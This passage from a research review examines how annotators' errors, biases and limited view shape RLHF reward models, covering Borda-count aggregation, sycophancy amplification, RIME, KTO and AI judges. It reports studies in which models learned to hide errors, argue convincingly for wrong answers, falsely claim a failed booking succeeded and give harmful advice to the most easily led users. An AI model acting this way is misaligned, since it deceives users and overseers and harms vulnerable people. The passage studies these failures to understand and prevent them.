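The advantage becomes a disadvantage when the algorithm has the wrong model of the person's errors. Suppose a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because they do not notice a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes only random errors infers that the person cares little about the larger reward. In the simulations, such mistakes could make the algorithm's conclusions worse than its initial guess. An algorithm given the right kind of error but not its strength often did better than one that assumed random errors.

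These people were all simulated, so the researchers could tell the algorithm exactly how each one erred. A developer usually does not know this about real people and, by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, has to learn it from something other than the choices being interpreted. The convenient kind of random error is also unrealistic because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly to make it. The paper shows that if we assume only that someone's mistakes fade as they learn, we can generally find out which action they prefer in each situation but nothing about how they rank the others.

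### Pooling people who want different things

This section has so far considered only one teacher. Reward models learn from many, usually without information about who made each judgement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

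They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot. The equivalent score for an answer is the average chance that it is preferred to each of the other answers.

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers. A is brief, B is detailed, and C is a rambling version of B. Sixty annotators like brevity and rank them A, B, C. Forty like detail and rank them B, C, A.

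| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (brief) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B (detailed) | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C (rambling) | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although a majority prefers A to both B and C. If the developer had left out C, A would have won 60% to 40%. So an answer's score depends partly on which other answers the developer happened to collect, including bad ones.

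The example also shows that annotators may have a reason to lie. If the sixty who like brevity pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and their favourite, A, wins.

A second problem is that comparisons leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of reward by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 units, mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average reward from comparisons alone. They also note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good if a small group has dangerous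 ones.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the highest average reward that any answer could give a population with the average reward of the answer that RLHF selects. If each person's rewards run from 0 to 1, its formula implies that in the worst case the best answer gives at least 1.1 times as much average reward as RLHF's answer at β = 1 and about 8 times as much at β = 10, where a higher β means more reliable teachers. The worst-case ratio grows with reliability because more reliable teachers' choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. Nash learning, an alternative method that looks for a policy no other policy would beat in a vote, has a worst-case ratio about half as large when β is large.

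Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect of hidden context in the HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the dataset and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, and the model trained on harmlessness did so for 3.7%. The model trained on both did so for 25.1%, although the annotators had not been asked to balance the two goals.

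The theorem about Borda counts assumes that data is unlimited, that the reward model can give each answer any score, and that every pair of answers is compared equally often. Real datasets contain a few answers per prompt, and the reward model has to generalise from one prompt to another, so it will follow the Borda count only approximately. Hidden context is almost universal, but it does little harm if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. The researchers showed that the reward model then still ranks answers by their average reward. However, differences in income, taste or instructions affect some answers much more than others.

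### Teachers who see only part of the behaviour

An annotator who reads a chatbot's reply sees all of it, but someone who rates an agent that has browsed websites or installed software may see only a short report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF teaches an agent when the teacher has to guess the rest.

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. The teacher sees only a log. If the log contains nothing about the installation, either the agent did not try, or it tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a success is worth 6. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, because a hidden error is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the teacher thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden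 failure, and so values the log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward in the teacher's eyes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors unless the teacher believes that an empty log means a hidden failure at least 80% of the time.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a distrustful teacher assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent therefore learns to produce a long log that the teacher would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare the agent to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

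They call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and proved that they cover every case. Let J be a policy's true average reward, E⁺ the average amount by which the teacher overestimates its behaviour, and E⁻ the average amount by which the teacher underestimates it. The reward that RLHF maximises is

J + E⁺ − E⁻

If RLHF prefers a policy that is truly worse than the best one, J has fallen while the total has risen. Either E⁺ must have grown, so the agent looks better than it is, or E⁻ must have shrunk, so the agent has given up some true performance to make a good impression. The definition of deception concerns only the teacher's false beliefs, not the agent's intent.

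Telling the algorithm what the teacher believes helps, but not always. In three of four simulated cases where standard RLHF failed, an algorithm that knew the teacher's beliefs found the best policy, though in one of the three it did so by luck. The teacher's feedback can still be ambiguous. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the teacher whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the algorithm can learn only the average value of the two outcomes from the teacher's judgements. When feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the teacher's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward.

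The central assumption, that teachers miss part of what matters, is realistic and becomes more so as agents work for longer on their own. Even a teacher who can see everything may not have time to read it. The theorem's other assumptions are less realistic. It assumes that teachers calculate the expected reward over everything that might have happened, with only random errors, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. It also assumes that teachers never learn how the agent tends to behave. If they knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their estimates would be right on average and the agent would have no incentive to mislead them. A real teacher who catches an agent hiding errors will trust its next empty log less, but still won't know its policy exactly.

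### How training amplifies a small bias

Annotators have at most a modest preference for agreement in most datasets, yet a chatbot can end up far more agreeable than the people who trained it. Shapira and colleagues derived how this happens from the exact solution of the RLHF problem, which weights each answer by e^(ηr). Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it does not. Then training changes the rate of agreement by

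Cov(g, e^(ηr)) / average of e^(ηr)

where Cov is the covariance, and both quantities refer to the answers of the original model. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have above-average values of e^(ηr), so agreement increases exactly when it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers. The formula works for any other feature too, such as length or a confident tone.

When optimisation pressure is weak, whether training makes a model agree more or less often depends only on whether agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections. This reward gap comes from the annotators. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. For annotators who choose agreement 62% of the time, the log-odds are log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

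A model that agrees with false claims 40% of the time before this training has odds of agreeing of 0.4/0.6. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.5η).

| Optimisation pressure η | Share of false claims the model agrees with |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 8 | 97% |

From η = 2 onwards, the model agrees more often than the annotators did, although no annotator has changed their mind. The final rate also depends on the starting rate. A model that at first agrees with only 1% of false claims would reach just 7% at η = 4.

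Real rewards vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, which can change the result. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. They still choose agreement in most comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it fall slightly below zero, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. Strong optimisation depends mainly on the best-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

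To stop the increase, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = (1/η) × log(average of e^(ηr) for agreeing answers / average of e^(ηr) for corrections)

or 0 if this is negative. In the example, λ is 0.5 at every η, which cancels the reward gap and keeps the model at 40%. They proved that among all policies that agree no more often than the original model, the one this penalty produces is closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. It does not bring agreement below its starting level. It also requires a program that recognises agreement, including the subtle kind, and knows which claims are false. Training may exploit that program's errors just as it exploits those of a reward model. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty.

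The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact solution. Real training only approximates that solution and can introduce new errors. Shapira and colleagues' formula for another method, best-of-N, needs no such approximation. In best-of-N, the model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny gap can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction, a model that agrees 40% of the time will agree 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time when it picks the best of four.

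They tested the prediction on factual questions with an added user mistake, either a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. Endorsements got the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N made the model endorse more mistakes on these questions and fewer on the rest. The model also endorsed more mistakes after reinforcement learning than before it.

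The direction of the change therefore matched the theory, and the researchers had measured the reward gap on answers from a different model than the one they tested. But they started from finished reward models, so the experiment does not show that annotators' preferences caused the gaps. They suspect that some of the bias arises because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, chatbots should learn more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, but the researchers leave this as a conjecture.

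## Tests with simulated teachers, and methods that correct for human error

When an annotator prefers one clip of a walking robot to another, researchers cannot be sure whether the choice was a mistake, because they don't know the annotator's true reward. They avoid this problem by simulating the teacher. They pick a task that already has a reward function, hide the function from the learning algorithm, and write a program that uses it to choose between clips. They can then introduce errors into the program's choices and measure how much true reward the agent loses. The program can also answer thousands of questions almost instantly.

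### B-Pref and its faulty teachers

Earlier tests mostly used simulated teachers that never made a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered this unrealistic, and in *B-Pref* they published a set of test tasks with six simulated teachers, one perfect and five that each differ from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect | Picks the clip with the higher partial return |
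| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip contains enough reward |
| Indifferent | Calls the clips equal if their partial returns are close |

The short-sighted teacher could also be called forgetful, because the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the weight. The skipping and indifferent teachers use a threshold of 10% of the reward the agent currently earns in a clip of that length, so they become more demanding as the agent improves.

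Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on simulated walking robots and robot arms. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent teachers, but often did badly with the mistaken and random ones. The random teacher errs in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, so even a correct model of its errors could not make up for the information lost.

On the hardest walking task, the teacher that skipped some comparisons and the teacher that could call a tie were both more useful than the perfect one. A perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when the difference is trivial, and the algorithm may then give that choice too much weight.

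*B-Pref* shows its results for each teacher in charts, but *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms *B-Pref* tested. The walking scores are total rewards out of 1,000, and the other scores are success rates.

| Teacher | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
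| Indifferent | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Results varied so much between runs that most differences among the first four rows could be due to chance, but the drop in the last row is much larger. Short-sighted teachers may do little harm here because one second of steady walking looks much like the next. But in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), agents learned less well from teachers who gave too much weight to either the beginning or the end of a clip.

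### Which wrong answers do the most damage

Cheng and colleagues designed an algorithm, RIME, to cope with wrong answers. It sets aside answers to which the reward model assigns a low probability, and reverses any with a probability below 1 in 1,000. Across five error rates, RIME raised average success at pressing a button from 50% to 86% and the average four-legged walking score from 209 to 416.

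In another test of RIME, five students with no background in robotics taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, but the robot still learned to do repeated backflips from 100 comparisons. Some of these disagreements may not have been mistakes, since a good backflip is hard to define in a formula.

This kind of filtering works best when errors are scattered. If teachers keep making the same error about similar clips, the reward model learns the error and then treats the correct answers as implausible. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with errors concentrated on certain pairs, such as clips that looked alike or pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. When 10% of answers were wrong, the agent scored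 lower with these concentrated errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 combinations of robot and error pattern.

The effect depended on the robot. With 30% of answers wrong, a running robot scored 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs the model was least sure about. The two-legged walker scored higher with the concentrated errors, at 498 compared with 363 for random ones. These scores are averages of only five runs.

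In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a similar problem in reward models for chatbots. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset of crowdworkers' choices. Reversing labels on the clearest pairs had little effect on the reward model, but reversing them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed what it had learned. This is worrying because people are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs.

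Errors on close pairs are not always so harmful. Li and colleagues had a small AI model compare images of a pole balancing on a cart. The model was wrong 46% of the time, mostly about images that looked nearly the same, yet the agent learned from its answers to balance the pole. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. One likely explanation is that an unsure teacher gets about half of the close pairs right, so the errors roughly cancel out. In Wu's test, all the closest pairs were labelled wrongly, which is a systematic bias.

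A developer may not notice the damage from wrong labels. When Wu reversed a random 10% of labels, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when Wu reversed about 16% of labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

### Adjusting β to the feedback and the teacher

The simplest way to account for human error is to treat some feedback as more reliable than the rest. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal and colleagues estimated a separate rationality level, β, for each type of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. In simulations and a study with real people, these values gave better estimates of the reward than a default β, even when people had systematic biases.

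They found that overestimating β can be especially harmful. Suppose an algorithm is deciding whether A or B is better by 1, and the teacher picks B. That choice multiplies the odds that B is better by e^β. At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, which a few later choices can outweigh. At β = 5 it is 148, so the algorithm treats even one mistaken choice as near proof that B is better.

The best type of feedback also depends on the person. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations when people perform a task very badly, even if β is the same for both. For example, someone who can't land a spacecraft may still be able to tell which of two landings is better.

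In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) simulated 21 people, each with a different β between 0 and 4, who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. Before each question, the algorithm calculated whose answer would improve its estimate most on average, and selected that person.

Always asking the most reliable person was a poor strategy because random errors help to show how much better one option is, as Chan and colleagues also found. The algorithm therefore asked reliable people early, to find out which restaurants were better, and less reliable people later, to find out by how much.

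Barnett and colleagues assumed that the algorithm already knew every teacher's β and that all teachers had the same tastes. A developer would have to estimate β from questions with known answers, and might mistake someone with unusual tastes for someone careless. A low β also describes random errors, so it cannot represent a bias such as consistently choosing flattery over the better answer.

### Learning the bias from data

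Another approach is to train a neural network to learn how people make decisions, including their biases. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in a 2019 paper, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a network to imitate the planning of simulated people and used it to infer what those people wanted.

Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The method is also subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so it needs either some tasks in which the goal is known or an assumption, such as that people usually plan fairly well.

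### KTO and the psychology of gains and losses

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based a training method on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In the form that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of an outcome z relative to a reference point z₀ is

(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss.

A gain of $100 is therefore worth about 57 and a loss of $100 about −129. The exponent makes each additional dollar matter a little less, and the factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion.

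KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label for each answer, good or bad, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It does without a separate reward model. Instead, it measures how much more likely training has made an answer:

r = log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the original one. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the policy now gives. The value of an answer is then

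λ_good × logistic(c(r − z₀)) if its label is good, and λ_bad × logistic(c(z₀ − r)) if its label is bad.

Training maximises the average value, so it makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The constant c controls how quickly the curve flattens, and the two λs set the weight of good and bad labels. (The paper writes c as β, but it does not measure a teacher's reliability.)

The curve is flat at both ends, so examples that are very easy or very hard for the policy have little effect. This can protect the policy from wrong labels, because it will often assign a very low probability to a terrible answer labelled as good. The method can also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

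KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. DPO is a common method that trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of school mathematics problems, while one trained with DPO solved 40.0%. With one model, KTO still did better than DPO after researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. Later work has adopted KTO, including *MR-Align* (2025), which uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

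Despite its name, KTO has no loss aversion in its standard form, because it weights good and bad labels equally (both λs are 1). Making bad labels count twice as much as good ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of human loss aversion, lowered the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%. After adjusting for the number of good and bad examples, the researchers recommend giving good labels 1 to 1.5 times the weight of bad ones. They suggest giving bad labels more weight only for purposes such as preventing toxic answers.

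The shape of the curve seems to matter. Replacing it with a straight line lowered the mathematics score to 42.0%, and removing the reference point lowered it to 49.5%. But a curve can help training for technical reasons even if it doesn't resemble human psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly judge text differently from how they judge monetary gambles.

KTO also does not correct what annotators get wrong. If people give a thumbs-up to confident falsehoods, it makes confident falsehoods more likely.

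### An AI judge that looks for bias

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to correct such errors by giving each choice its own β. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a classic from psychology. People read that Linda is outspoken and was concerned about discrimination as a student, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second option, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

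In their method, an AI judge reads the question, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The algorithm then sets

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a D of 0.3 gave a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.5 gave a β of 0.05. The method therefore comes close to deleting suspicious choices.

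Suppose three annotators choose the biased answer to a question and one chooses the sound answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward model scores the sound answer 1.1 lower than the biased one. A different fixed β would change the size of this gap but not its direction. If the judge instead gives each biased choice a β of 0.05 and the sound choice a β of 0.95, the best-fitting model scores the sound answer about 2.6 higher.

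D depends on both the question and the annotator's answer. Someone who answers the Linda problem correctly provides useful information, which would be lost if a method discounted every answer to a tricky question. In a small test, a version that used only the question got 9.4% of answers right, while one that also used the chosen answer got 54.6%.

The main experiment used CogBias, a set of about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each case to a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and used a program to simulate the annotators' choices. They trained a reward model on these choices, used it to train a language model, and tested how often that model gave the sound answer to 2,900 new questions. The untuned model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

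| Biased labels for each sound label | Fixed β = 1 | β set by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased labels outnumbered sound ones three to one, other fixed values of β and random values did no better than β = 1. The method also worked with a second language model, raising its score from 45.8% to 60.0%, and it barely affected performance on a separate test of truthfulness. But guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the 53.5% in the last row is little better than chance.

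The benefit depended almost entirely on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases it identified more than 85% of the time, the trained model scored over 80 percentage points higher than one trained with a fixed β. For four biases on which the judge did little better than guess, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues say a poor judge did no further harm, but they compared the result with a model that had already learned to give biased answers almost every time. On those four biases, the trained model was probably much worse than the untuned one.

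The researchers gave the judge 20 examples of each bias with known answers, and reversed its scores for any bias where it tended to pick the wrong answer. After this correction, it identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. They did not test simpler uses of the judge, such as deleting suspicious choices or replacing them with the judge's own, so it is unclear whether adjusting β is better than either.

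### Programmed faults and real people

A simulated teacher has only the faults its designers gave it. None of the teachers in *B-Pref*, for example, is programmed to encourage beginners or favour flattery. Cheng and colleagues warn that simulated errors may differ from those of real people, and call for more realistic simulations.

The difference between human and simulated teachers does not always matter much. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people, unlike the simulated teachers, often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true rewards. Yet agents trained on the human ratings performed only slightly worse than those trained on the simulated ones. However, the people were rating simple robot movements with a clear goal, which leaves less room for bias than rating a conversation does.

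Horter and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation. Textbook questions about bias have correct answers, and a language model's training data probably covered many of them. But an annotator's preference for a warm reply over a blunt one is not a logical error, and there is no correct answer for how much of it is bias, so nobody can check whether a judge is right to discount it.

Discounting what people say they want can also be paternalistic. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, since many people would change their answer once they understood the explanation, but less so when someone has thought about a reply and still likes it. Training the annotators instead, as in the delivery-van experiments, at least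 leaves the final choice to them. The agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues does not reinterpret anyone's choices, but someone still has to decide which agreement to penalise.

### Replacing annotators with AI judges

If an AI judge can spot human bias, a developer might prefer to let it make all the comparisons, because it does not get tired and costs much less than a person. But its accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task. When Li and colleagues used larger models to judge the pole-balancing task, the error rate fell from 46% to less than 1%. In a harder task, where a robot arm pushed a football into a goal, even the largest model was wrong 30% of the time, partly because the goal sometimes hid the ball.

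AI judges also have biases. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) found that language models were more biased than people towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas. The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. In the MultiPref comparisons, an AI annotator favoured the same traits as people, but more strongly. Replacing many human annotators with one model also removes the chance that the annotators' different biases will partly cancel out.

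Wu compared how firmly people and AI judges hold their choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers, and Wu sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They did not object in 91% of 200 such cases, and some gave reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many preferences are weak, although failing to notice a swap does not prove the original choice was wrong.

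Most of the 15 AI judges did better when Wu falsely told them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some seem to have relied on rereading the reasons they had written. When the first reply contained only the choice and no reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

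The judges did much worse under social pressure. When Wu correctly stated their choice but pushed them to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so current rates may differ. Developers also rarely argue with a judge during data collection, but the result matters more if the judge can see what the user or developer hopes to hear.

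An AI judge may be more useful for checking annotators than for replacing them. It could flag a choice that looks biased, explain why, and ask the annotator to decide again. The annotator could then correct a slip like the one in the Linda problem, or keep a preference that the judge had mistaken for bias. Wu's findings suggest that the annotator should see both answers again, because people easily accept a false account of what they chose.

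## What happens to models trained on such feedback

An annotator's preference for confident or agreeable answers matters only if it changes how the finished model behaves. Researchers can test this by training two copies of the same model that differ only in the feedback they receive. Released chatbots are harder to interpret because their replies also depend on pretraining, the example answers they imitated, the developer's standing instructions and stored memories of the user. Shapira and colleagues prove a theorem showing how training can amplify a small preference for agreement. They note that most earlier evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is observational and does not cleanly separate the causes.

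### Answers that convince but are wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could check both the model's answers and the evaluators' judgements.

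The researchers used Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, two 7-billion-parameter models that are far behind current ones. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. People in a pilot study had also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

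Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
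| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF. Evaluators used the full three minutes on story answers both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they had not become lazier.

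Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

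Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted increased much less than with the flawed reward. The larger increase therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing stories

The reward in this experiment had a more basic flaw than human error. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment's code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. According to GPT-4o, the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models saw none of the story. The model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little besides how the argument sounded.

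Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little. It can't fully explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose, although they attribute that pattern entirely to it.

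The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The original code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that such cuts are common in popular training software and that a reward model that isn't shown the story imitates a person with no time to read a long article.

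The critique does not change the fact that the original evaluators accepted more wrong answers. But the experiment is better evidence about what happens when whoever gives the reward cannot check the facts than about RLHF in general. Lang and colleagues analysed the same situation mathematically. A developer can avoid it by giving annotators the source text and enough time to read it.

### Training on users' approval

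A developer can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users, who have more at stake in the answers than paid annotators do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this kind of training with simulated users. (Carroll is also a co-author of the critique of Wen's experiment.)

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then used KTO, which needs only good and bad labels, to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process several times. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

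Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval. In the booking task, a tool failed without the user seeing it, and users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. When users wanted support for a harmful plan, it learned to encourage them.

This can happen even when few users reward bad behaviour. In one version, only 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems were easily led, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice almost only to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests contained nothing like the conversations in which it behaved harmfully.

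Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, even as 75% of the total, only slightly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on standard tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data was more effective, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips instead.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would react and acknowledge that some reactions were unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do when users reward bad advice, but it doesn't measure how many real users do so. The pattern also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Annotator feedback is probably harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

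### Agreement from other parts of training

Sycophancy may also come from sources other than human preferences. In a more recent training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced the human judges with an AI judge and changed only its instructions. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. A language model then wrote scoring rules for each value and its opposite. The request did not mention sycophancy, yet the rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate [the user's] views".

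The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each set of rules. After 1,000 steps, copies trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite. This gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps, and by the end the copies trained to show the value agreed more for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was sometimes reversed. The effect is modest and depends on the value, but it shows that a developer can make a model agree more by describing kindness carelessly in its training rules.

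Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models through imitation of example answers and preference training to the released chatbots. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers measured how firmly a model held its answer by

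lead = log(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

and measured the influence of a suggestion by how much it reduced this lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%. The lead is log 3, or 1.1, so a suggestion that takes away 1.5 changes the answer. If a trained model gives the two answers 96% and 1%, its lead is about 4.6 and the same suggestion changes nothing. Someone who only counts changed answers would conclude that the trained model is less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both models equally.

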